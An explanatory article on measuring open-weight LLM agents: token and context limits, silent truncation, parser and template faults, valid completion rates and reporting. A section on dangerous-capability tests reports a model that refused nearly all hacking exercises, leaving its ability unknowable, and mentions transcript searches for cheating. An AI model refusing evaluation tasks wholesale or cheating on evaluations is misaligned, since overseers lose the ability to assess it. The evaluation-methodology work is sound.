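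CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro against other models in April 2026. It gave each model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and 1 million on two harder agent benchmarks. DeepSeek solved 74% of the repairs, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and names the token budget as one likely reason. An equal budget may still lower some models' scores more than others.

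### Equal cost and equal time

Equal cost suits a buyer who wants to know what a fixed sum will achieve. It lets a cheap open-weight model use more tokens than an expensive closed one. But the cheaper of two models can depend on the task. CAISI lists these prices per million tokens:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

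A run with 200,000 tokens of new input, 750,000 cached and 50,000 of output would cost about $0.53 with DeepSeek and $0.43 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the run had 50,000 tokens of new input and 200,000 of output instead, it would cost $0.79 with DeepSeek and $0.99 with GPT-5.4 mini. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Those percentages include only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the money spent on failures. An open-weight model also has no single price, because each provider sets its own.

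Irregular's measure, cost per success, does include failures. It divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI mentions a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, the smaller budget takes at most 40 million tokens per success, and the larger one at least

0.7 × 50 million / 0.3 ≈ 117 million.

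The small budget is more efficient here, but it is a worse measure of what the model can do. Running many short attempts might not close the gap, since the 5% may come entirely from a few easy tasks.

An equal time limit matters if the user needs an answer by a deadline. It is the least suitable rule for comparing models, because the results also depend on the speed of the server. Generating 10,000 tokens of thinking takes 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second, but only 50 seconds at 200 tokens per second. The same open-weight model could therefore pass on a fast provider and time out on a slow one. *Agent in a Bottle* combines a limit of 10 hours with one of 5 million weighted tokens and lets the agent check how much of each remains, so that it can at least plan its work.

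### Each model's own best setting

The remaining option is to use the settings each developer recommends. CAISI did this for DeepSeek's maximum output length, temperature and thinking mode, but gave every model the same total budget. To check its configuration, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The match makes it unlikely that the output limit cut off the model's thinking on such questions. The check doesn't cover tool calls or establish whether a budget of 1 million tokens is enough for an agent.

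Recommended settings protect a model from a cap its developer never intended, such as 2,048 tokens for a thinking Qwen3. If these settings also covered the total budget, a developer could raise its model's score by recommending an enormous one. McFadyen and colleagues advise comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve. CAISI's division of the two limits fits well with this advice. The limit on a single response should be set for each model, because it exists only to let the model finish. The total budget should be the same for all models, because it determines how much work each can do.

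## Context limits: what the model can still see

An agent can have most of its token budget left and still run out of context, because the prompt and reply for each request must fit in the context window together, and the prompt grows with every step. Yao and colleagues report that the average run in Harness-Bench added about 21,700 tokens of new text over 16 requests, not counting the system prompt and tool definitions. At that rate, about 1,350 tokens per request, a 4,096-token context window would be full after three requests, even if the system prompt and tools took up no room.

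### What happens when the context is full

Suppose an agent has to read forty invoices and write `totals.json`. The first message specifies two fields, `vendor_id` and `total_eur`, and the context fills up halfway through the invoices.

If the server rejects the next request and the harness stops, there is no file to grade. If a little room is left in the context window, the log may end partway through a tool call.

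Some software drops the oldest messages instead, and the message with the field names is among the first it drops. The model still sees the latest invoices and may write a file with reasonable field names, such as `vendor` and `amount`, but the grader rejects the file. The software may also drop the tool definitions, because they usually come near the start of the prompt. Without them, the model has to guess the argument names from its earlier calls, or it stops calling tools.

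Shortening old tool results is less drastic, but it can remove an error message with the name of a missing field, so the model repeats the mistake. A summary tends to keep the gist but lose exact strings. For example, "Write the totals to a JSON file" may summarize an instruction accurately but omit the field names.

The harness's transcript may still contain the full first message. A reviewer who reads it will think the model ignored a clear instruction, unless they also check the prompt the model received and find the instruction missing.

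Servers can also replace the oldest turns with a summary. LocalAI's *Context compression* describes an option, off by default, that does this once a request passes a set share of the context window. It keeps each tool call with its result so that the model doesn't see a result without the call that produced it.

Yao and colleagues describe a task in which Qwen3.8-27B exceeded the context limit in two harnesses. Nanobot resent almost the same request, with all 115 messages, and the server rejected it again. Goose asked for a summary in a separate call and continued with the summary and the original task, which cut the input from 64,007 tokens to 8,398. Goose still failed the task because it never got the required build tools working and wrote the output file by hand.

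The rejection also came early. The study had set the harnesses to begin managing the context at 200,000 tokens, but Goose's last accepted request had 64,007. This is probably because the space reserved for the reply counts towards the limit, and the study reserved each model's maximum reply length. On a server with a context of 131,072 tokens, for example, reserving 65,536 for the reply leaves 65,536 for the prompt.

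### Advertised and configured length

A model's advertised context length is the most it can handle. The server's configuration sets the actual limit, which is often far lower because a long context uses a lot of memory.

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, sets its default context length according to the graphics card's memory. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of 4k tokens for cards with less than 24 GiB, 32k for those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k above that. The same page recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, which is more than the two lower defaults provide. Ollama's *FAQ* gives a single default of 4,096 tokens, which contradicts the first page for cards with 24 GiB or more. The command `ollama ps` shows the length in use on a given machine.

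According to the documentation of Stanford Sherlock, a university computing cluster, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 and other models support up to 128k tokens of context but get only 4k on GPUs with less memory unless the user changes the setting. Models in Ollama's cloud service run at their maximum context by default, so an evaluator who compares a local model with a cloud model through Ollama may be giving them very different context lengths.

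The default context length also depends on the serving software. Docker's *Configuration options* lists a default of 4,096 tokens when its model runner uses the llama.cpp engine and the model's full trained length when it uses vLLM, but notes that the actual default varies by model.

According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama, the server drops the oldest messages when a prompt is too long and keeps the system messages where it can. It returns no error and records the truncation only in the debug log. In the invoice example, the server would keep the system prompt and drop the field names. Ollama's own page on context length doesn't explain what happens to a prompt that is too long.

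Each response includes a `prompt_eval_count` field, which Ollama's *Generate a chat message* defines as the number of tokens in the prompt. If that number stops rising while the harness's history keeps growing, the server is probably dropping messages.

A short context can also cause empty output, which can be mistaken for the model having no answer. The Autodidacts' *How to increase Ollama context length* describes how glm-ocr, a model for reading text in images, returned empty output at the default of 4,096 tokens. The environment variable that Ollama documents for raising the limit had no effect in that case, which is another reason to check the context length in use.

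### Tool results that disappeared before the model read them

Harnesses usually shorten old tool results on the assumption that the model has already used them, but Nanobot sometimes removed new ones. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in Nanobot and found that in 38 of them (16%), a compaction notice had replaced a tool result before the model saw it. The model asked to read a file and received the notice instead of the contents, even though the tool had read the file correctly and a log of tool executions would show no error.

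In one run, the agent had to repair code that tracks requests across several services. It repeatedly read the source in small pieces and didn't write any code until request 46. The run took 67 requests, compared with 12 in Codex and 14 in Goose. A harness with a limit of 40 requests would have ended the run before the agent wrote any code, making the model look unable to program.

At one point in this run, compaction cut the tool results from 17,185 characters to 3,792, while the model's reasoning grew from 65,760 to 142,765. Nanobot was discarding the code but keeping the model's reasoning about it. At about four characters per token, the reasoning and results together came to about 37,000 tokens, far below the study's threshold of 200,000. Reserving many tokens for the reply may have triggered compaction here too, but that is a guess.

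It isn't clear how much the lost results lowered the score. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 60.9 in Nanobot and 68.3 in Codex, its best harness. If the removals explained the whole gap, each affected run would have to lose

7.4 / 0.16 ≈ 46 points

on average. That seems too much, since the model could often recover the text by reading it again in smaller pieces. Nanobot probably has other weaknesses as well.

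### LOCA-bench: the same instructions with more to read

Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in several ways, so a low score on long tasks doesn't show that the context was the problem. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tried to isolate the effect of context by keeping the instructions fixed and changing only the amount of information in the environment.

In one task, the agent collects final-exam dates from a course website and from emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails, and can produce a few or many. To measure the size of the environment, the researchers run a script that calls the tools, gathers everything an agent would need to read, and counts the tokens, a total they call the environment description length. The benchmark has 15 such tasks at seven lengths from 8K to 256K tokens, with five versions of each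 task, for 75 runs per length. The grader compares the final state of the files and databases with the correct one and gives no partial credit.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at six of the lengths:

| Model | Weights | Context limit | 8K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
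| GPT-5.2 | closed | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | open | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

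At 8K tokens, the closed models averaged 77% and the open models 75%. At 96K, the averages were 40% and 17%. A benchmark with only short tasks would therefore have shown almost no difference between two groups that differ greatly on long tasks.

The advertised limit explains little of this. Kimi has a longer context than Claude and did worst, and Gemini, with by far the longest, solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.2 at every length. The limit may have hurt DeepSeek, whose score fell from 45% to 16% between 64K and 96K tokens. When a prompt was too long, the harness kept only the most recent part. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Claude called tools more often than the other models, largely to recover the text that had been removed. Since both models could still call tools, the tool definitions had probably not been removed.

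The amount of work in the benchmark also grows with the context. An agent with ten times as many exams has ten times as many chances to enter one wrongly, and a single wrong entry fails the task. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if the model used long contexts perfectly.

The transcripts show failures that were rare in short runs. One agent fetched the first 100 products of a shop with more than 200, found no match, and stopped. Another read a vibration value of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A third was told to add its results to `record.csv` without changing the column names, but it never opened the file and used different names. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction following, but the agent would have produced the same wrong file if the harness had dropped the instruction from its context.

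#### Helping the model with a long context

The researchers also tried several ways to reduce the load at 128K. The most successful was letting the model write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps long intermediate outputs out of the context. DeepSeek's score rose from 10.7% to 24.0%, Gemini's from 21.3% to 30.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 49.3%. Claude's rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of the feature and to 49.3% with Anthropic's.

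Other aids helped only some models. When the harness displayed the remaining context after each call, Gemini's score rose by 12 points to 33.3%, but DeepSeek's fell to 4.0%. Tuning the harness on Gemini would have widened Gemini's lead over DeepSeek from 11 points to 29.

Zhang and colleagues later ran newer models on the 256K version. MiniMax M3, the open-weight model that did so much better in Codex than in OpenCode, had these results in all four harnesses:

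| MiniMax M3 at 256K, % | Codex | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 87.0 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Valid completion rate | 98.0 | 32.3 | 97.3 | 39.7 |

In Codex, it beat OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, which solved 76.0% in the same harness. The large gap in the earlier study is therefore not a fixed property of open-weight models. In Pi and DeepAgents, most of MiniMax's runs did not end normally, which explains much of the loss. In OpenCode, nearly all of its runs ended normally, but most of the answers were still wrong.

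All four open-weight models in the study by Zhang and colleagues did best in the Codex harness. Across the 16 combinations of model and harness, the harness accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the model for 9%, with the rest due to particular pairings. Zhang and colleagues point to differences in how the harnesses select context, manage tool results and decide to stop, but they don't separate the effects of these differences. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Codex used about 86% fewer tokens than Pi and scored 22 points higher. That resembles the gain from keeping intermediate outputs out of the context, though it doesn't prove that Codex works the same way.

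### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

With each new request, the harness can either resend the model's earlier thinking with the rest of the history or delete it to save room. If the harness deletes it, the model still sees its past actions and their results, but not the thinking behind them. The shortened history also differs from what the model saw in training if its developer trained it on histories that include past thinking.

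A harness can unintentionally remove a model's thinking from the conversation history. Ollama's chat interface returns thinking in a separate field, but the documented fields for a message in the next request are only the role, content, images and tool calls. A developer who follows that list will send the history back without the thinking. The server may accept undocumented fields, but the developer would have to know that.

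The evidence on the effects of deletion is mixed. At 128K in LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues deleted all but the most recent thinking once a run passed a set length. DeepSeek solved one more task out of 75, Gemini five more, and GPT-5.2 one fewer. These differences could easily be due to chance. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, many runs probably had nothing deleted, because deletion began only at 200,000 tokens and their runs without it averaged 101,000 and 141,000.

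The Nanobot run kept too much old reasoning, which took up room in the context while the source code disappeared from it. In the session that Ronacher continued, deleting old reasoning halved Claude Opus 4.8's invalid edits, so keeping it isn't always better. Evaluators should follow the developer's instructions for each model where they exist, and otherwise run a few long tasks both with the old reasoning and without it.

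## How to tell a lack of ability from a measurement fault

A zero on an agent benchmark can come from the model or from its template, parser, constraint, token limit or context length. Six checks separate most of these causes, starting with those that take the least effort. A setup can have several faults at once, as Kimi K2's did, so finding one doesn't rule out others.

### Reading and replaying the model's text

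Every later check depends on the raw output. For each request, the harness should save the exact prompt that the chat template produced, the generated text before parsing, the parser's result and the finish reason. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* rescored 33,583 runs with a stricter grader, but it had kept only the final answers and step counts for the open-weight models. The new grader could therefore check only part of those models' work, and their scores aren't comparable with those of the closed models.

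A careless count from raw text can still be wrong. Wang and Sang initially recorded that Llama 3.1 8B had used the testing tool on 97 of 100 problems. Their program hadn't checked the tool's name, and in 23 of those cases the model had called something else, so the correct figure was 74. Raw text also doesn't show calls that a mask blocked during generation.

The second check is a positive control, a test that should succeed if the apparatus works. The evaluator runs Wilson's one-request test with the server set to require a call, and also checks the function name and arguments. Wherever the server offers this setting, Wang and Sang insist on a passing result before they interpret a zero. They also published a 98-line script that sends a standard request in both automatic and forced mode.

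Results in forced mode don't show whether automatic mode works. vLLM usually applies no constraint in automatic mode, so a model that passes when forced may still fail there. Forcing a call can also cause the failure, as it did with Kimi K2.6's tool calls. The control is worth repeating with an earlier call and its result in the prompt, to catch faults that depend on the history.

If the control passes but the benchmark still records few calls, the evaluator can run the stored text through a second, more tolerant parser. This takes almost no compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything new. Wang and Sang used this method to find 97 calls in 100 responses that had scored zero. Replaying the text through the original parser's steps can also locate the fault. On τ-bench, all 789 unparsed call-like messages failed at the same point, because they lacked the expected tags.

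The second parser must not have access to the correct answers, or it may pick whichever fragment matches them. Replay also can't rescore multi-step tasks, as the Qwen2.5-Coder case showed.

### Changing the setup

Once replay shows that calls are going missing, changing one component at a time should show where, but it can miss a fault that involves two components. With Qwen2.5-Coder, neither the new parser nor the new template recovered any calls without the other. Two suspect components have four combinations of old and new versions, which are easy to test. Five have 2^5 = 32, which is feasible on ten tasks but hardly on a whole benchmark.

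A replacement component can introduce new problems. The worked examples in the new Qwen template called a weather tool that wasn't in Wang and Sang's test, so they rewrote the examples, which could have taught the model to call a nonexistent tool. A failed repair proves little. When Wang and Sang tried one of IBM's Granite models, neither the Hermes parser nor Granite's own parser found any calls, and they treated the result as uninformative.

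The fifth check is to rerun some tasks in the model's native format. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs when it had to write calls as plain text in the study's own format, and in 93.5% through native function calling. These figures measure attempts, not correct answers. The native format is not always best, since Qwen2.5-Coder solved more problems with plain-text actions than through its repaired tool interface.

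The last and most expensive check is to raise the token limits until scores stop rising, as McFadyen and colleagues do for total tokens in their budget curves. It makes sense to start with the limit on a single response and raise it until no response ends with the finish reason "length". If the curve is flat after that, more tokens don't help in this setup. There may still be a measurement fault, because an agent that keeps sending the same malformed call will do so even with ten times as many tokens.

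If a model still fails after all six checks, even though its calls parse and it has tokens left, it probably can't do the task with the tools it has.

### Valid completion rate

These checks examine one model in one setup. To compare many setups, Zhang and colleagues use the valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally with something to grade. If each run has a score between 0 and 1, then

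credit from valid runs = valid completion rate × mean score on valid runs.

An agent that finishes 80% of its runs and averages 0.5 on them scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An agent that finishes 40% of its runs and gets all of those right also scores 0.4. The first agent needs to get better at the tasks, while the second needs to finish more runs. The official score can be higher than this product because some invalid runs also receive credit.

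Zhang and colleagues ran four open-weight models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks. With two reference systems and some harder test conditions, this came to 52,168 runs. The most striking results are those of Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work that stretches over several days and includes images:

| Harness | Valid completion rate, % | Mean score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
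| Codex | 100.00 | 11.96 |
| Pi | 99.25 | 11.93 |
| OpenCode | 88.00 | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25 | 58.65 |

Kimi finished almost every run in Codex and Pi and earned very little credit there. In DeepAgents, nearly half the runs were invalid, but they still contributed 17.43 points. The mean score on DeepAgents' valid runs was therefore

(58.65 − 17.43) / 0.5325 ≈ 77.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether missing actions explained the low scores. In some responses, Kimi stated its next step in its reasoning but then made no tool call and wrote no visible text. This happened in 40.5% of the runs in Pi, 6.75% of those in Codex, and none in the other two harnesses. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones in the same harness, so the missing actions explain very little of a gap of nearly 50 points or more.

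The cause is still unknown. Kimi used few tokens in both harnesses, so it may have stopped early. Codex itself isn't the problem, because MiniMax M3 scored 58.5 and Qwen3.6 scored 61.2 with it on the same benchmark. So a valid completion rate near 100% doesn't prove that a model and a harness work well together.

DeepSeek V4 Flash shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Across the four harnesses, its average valid completion rate on four benchmarks stayed between 91.3% and 94.0%, while its LOCA-Bench score ranged from 20.7 to 50.7.

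The rate is better at showing where runs are lost. DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs to abnormal endings as to missing or unusable submissions, which points to interface errors, timeouts and poor recovery. Giving credit only to valid runs can also change a ranking. On the 45 software repairs, MiniMax M3 scored 31.1% in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex. With credit only for valid runs, its score drops to 25.6% in DeepAgents and remains 30.6% in Codex.

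Zhang and colleagues also combine the results into an index, on which a harness would score 100 if it were the best for every model on every benchmark. OpenCode scored 87.5, Pi 77.1, Codex 73.6 and DeepAgents 64.2. The difference between Pi and Codex could be due to chance.

### Why dropping invalid runs is biased

An evaluator who finds many invalid runs may want to leave them out and score the rest. In the following invented example, two models attempt 100 tasks once each, and every invalid run scores zero:

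| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 95 | 60 |
| Tasks solved | 57 | 45 |
| Solved, % of all runs | 57 | 45 |
| Solved, % of valid runs | 60 | 75 |
| Possible score if every run had been valid, % | 57 to 62 | 45 to 85 |

A leads by 12 points when all runs are counted, but B leads by 15 when only valid runs are. The last row gives the range of possible scores, from failing every invalid run to solving them all. A has five invalid runs, so with a working format it would have solved between 57 and 62 tasks. B has 40, so its range is 45 to 85. Because A's whole range lies inside B's, the data can't show which model would lead if every run had finished. B would have to solve at least 18 of its 40 lost tasks to be sure of beating A.

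The figure of 75% assumes that B would have done as well on the lost tasks as on the others. This is usually too generous. Long tasks offer more chances for a format error, and they also tend to be harder. Suppose that half of the 100 tasks are short and half are long. B finishes all 50 short tasks and solves 43 of them, but it finishes only 10 long ones and solves 2. That again makes 60 valid runs and 45 solved tasks. If B solved all the long tasks at the rate it managed on those 10, its score would be

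43 + 50 × (2 / 10) = 53,

which is below A's 57. Most of B's apparent lead came from leaving out the hard tasks.

Dropping failed runs can also bias a model's score downward, if the parser rejects answers to easy tasks. Dropping them is safe only when the cause of the failure is unrelated to the task or the model, as with a random server outage.

On AgentSkillOS, where agents produce files with the help of a large library of skills, MiniMax M3, for example, scored 36.4 over all runs in Codex and 93.5 in OpenCode. Only a little over a third of its Codex runs were valid, but those averaged 94.8. A table that left out invalid runs could therefore make Codex, MiniMax M3's worst harness, look like its best.

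Rerunning the lost tasks narrows the range, but it is fair only if the fault lay outside the model. Cho's rerun of GPT-OSS-120B was fair because a provider's daily limit had emptied twelve responses. If B's 40 invalid runs came from its own bad calls, a rerun would give B 40 second chances and A only five.

Soni excluded three of the 22 models in ToolFailBench from the main ranking, rather than excluding single runs. All three are open-weight. One produced unreadable tokens because of a mismatch in its template or in the code that turns tokens into text. The other two executed no tool calls on tasks that needed one, and for one of these Soni suspects the parser. Leaving a model unranked is better than publishing a false zero, but the ranking then covers only the models the evaluator managed to get working.

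### Should format failures count?

People who use an agent have a good reason to count format failures, because they depend on the whole system. A correct decision to refund a customer doesn't help if the refund never reaches the database. Coping with an unfamiliar interface is also an ability, and some format errors clearly come from the model, such as Kimi K2's calls to tools that weren't available. If evaluators excused every format failure, any developer could blame a bad score on the harness.

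Claims about the model itself require testing it through a fairer interface. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.00 or 0.96 on the same simple calls depending on the parser and template, so these scores can't be treated as measures of the weights. Models also make some errors that none could reliably avoid, such as using wrong argument names when the harness hides the parameter schemas. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports an experiment with such a harness, in which GPT-4o-mini made at least one call that failed the schema check in 79 of 175 runs. Some of these failures may not have been naming errors, but a test that penalizes a model for guessing a name wrongly is a poor measure of its ability to use tools.

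A common objection is that adapting the interface to each model can also bias the comparison. An evaluator who spends a week on one model's template and an hour on another's will partly measure their own effort. The objection is serious and applies especially to comparisons between a popular model and an obscure one.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring outputs in the same way for every model. Prompts and generation settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each one can do, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of its ability.

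Much of the dispute comes from using one number to answer several questions:

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Solved tasks out of all runs, standard setup | How well does this model work in this system as installed? |
| Solved tasks out of all runs, setup repaired for each model | What can the model do with an interface that suits it? |
| Valid completion rate | How often does the system deliver something to assess? |
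| Solved tasks out of valid runs | How good is the work when a run finishes? |
| Lowest and highest possible score | How much could the invalid runs change the result? |

Buyers need the first score, while claims about open-weight models in general should be based on the second. Both scores should count format errors that remain after a proper repair, because those errors come from the model. The score on valid runs helps with diagnosis but shouldn't decide a ranking.

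### What failed runs contain

Most failures of AI agents do not appear to be formatting faults. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 6,028 failed runs from 45 benchmarks. The runs came from three closed models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran in both its maker's harness and Terminus-2, a simple shell-based harness. Two people labelled 200 of the runs by type of failure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the rest.

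Wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and code changes that broke hidden tests were among the most common failures in every model and harness. Syntax errors and missing files occurred only occasionally. For these models in working setups, a score of zero usually means that the agent got the task wrong.

Gemini's labels agreed moderately with the human ones (κ = 0.51), so the exact shares are uncertain. The audit also included no open-weight models, which are the most exposed to serving faults. A reviewer reading the transcript can't see a call that the server dropped before the harness recorded it.

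Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from 29 benchmarks, includes results for five open-weight models and four closed ones. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored highest, at 28.0%, and the best open-weight result was 9.8%, by GLM 5.2 in Terminus-2. The failures include 453 timeouts without an answer, 361 near misses and 445 answers that were far off. The published pass rates imply about 74 more failures outside these groups.

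The timeouts make the comparison between open and closed models harder to interpret. The three highest-scoring models timed out in 18.7% of their runs and the other six in 36.7%. But the top three ran on their makers' own servers, while the other six, including all five open-weight models, ran through OpenRouter. Slower servers could account for some of the difference. On matched tasks, the timeout rate was also higher in Terminus-2 (42%) than in the harnesses that Shi and colleagues class as native (26%). For the six OpenRouter models, however, the "native" harness was Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

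A failure can also come from a broken task rather than from the model or the interface. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor-Index as broken. Four GAIA2 tasks depended on simulated events that the software never triggered, so every agent timed out. A SWE-bench Pro task required exact identifiers and log messages that its instructions did not include.

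Running a known correct solution through the grader would expose many measurement faults, but not all of them. One code translation benchmark accepted only programs with the same interface as its reference solution, so other correct programs failed. Testing the grader with that reference solution would not reveal the fault, because the solution would pass.

### When a low score is good news

Developers have good reason to look for a bug when their model does surprisingly badly on a coding benchmark. Evaluators have less incentive to look for one when a model scores low on a test for dangerous capabilities, because a low score is reassuring. If a parser drops every tool call, a model that could break into a computer system appears unable to do so, and the evaluator may see no reason to investigate. Refusal tests have the same weakness, because an agent whose calls never run can't carry out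 a harmful request even if it tries to comply.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case in which a model's failures couldn't show that it lacked ability. The institute ran nine models ten times each on 71 hacking exercises, in which the agent must find and submit a hidden string, producing 6,390 transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, had about 800 messages each. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

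B4 had typically sent these refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute found a negligible number of parsing errors in the log, so a check of the parser alone would have missed the problem. Reading transcripts and measuring their length revealed it. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve tasks it hadn't really attempted.

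The same review found that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set reasoning effort to high and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. Using so little reasoning could also make a model look less capable than it is, and the problem wouldn't be visible in the configuration file.

The cause in B4's case was refusal, not a lost tool call, but *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* contains a falsely reassuring result that did come from tool calls. The study tested how models cope with errors by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester. This raised the share of wrong final answers by 25 to 36 percentage points for five of seven models, but by only 0.6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which makes that model look very robust.

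Gemini executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely a call to alter. This was mainly because the harness gave a final answer priority over an action in the same message. About 95% of Gemini's answers were wrong with or without the change. An earlier version of the analysis had credited Gemini with rejecting 95% of the errors.

A control with harmless tasks guards against this. If an agent doesn't send a threatening email, the evaluator should check that it can send an ordinary one with the same tool. A risk assessment should also treat invalid runs in the opposite way from a normal benchmark. For model B in the invented example, a cautious assessment would start from 85%, because the data can't exclude it.

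### Official guidance

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices cover evaluations of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results.

The later guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and warns that wrong chat templates, bugs in the serving software, quantization and changes at a provider can all degrade a model, especially when evaluators host it themselves. It advises evaluators to try a few tasks first, compare the results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. It also recommends reading transcripts of failed runs to check for formatting errors and other problems.

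Comparing scores is quick but works only if the developer has published results on something similar. Agent evaluations are formally outside the document's scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

The guidance also recommends tuning prompts and settings on different tasks from those used for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator who repairs a template by adjusting it until the test score improves may be fitting it to the test tasks.

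Thousands of long transcripts are too many to read by hand, so the UK AI Security Institute combined manual review of a sample with simple statistics, keyword searches and a language model that labelled individual messages. CAISI uses language models to search transcripts for cheating, with a rubric of known types and a category for anything else. Evaluators could search for lost tool calls in the same way, provided the transcripts include the raw text. According to Shi and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's crossed comparison of 21,730 runs separates the effects of model, harness and benchmark.

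### What to report

Wang and Sang propose that each tool-use result come with a record of the exact interface and of how many calls survived each stage. Together with the other checks, this suggests a short list for any published agent score:

- the exact model version, provider or serving software, quantization, chat template and parser
- the harness version, the tool schemas, the retry rule and any constraints on the output
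- the limits on response length, total tokens, context and time, with the sampling and reasoning settings
- the number of tool calls the model attempted, the parser accepted and the harness executed, and the number of results that reached the model
- the number of request errors and of responses that hit the token limit
- the score over all runs, the valid completion rate, and the lowest and highest possible scores
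- any repairs made for particular models, with scores before and after
- the raw outputs, or a way to obtain them
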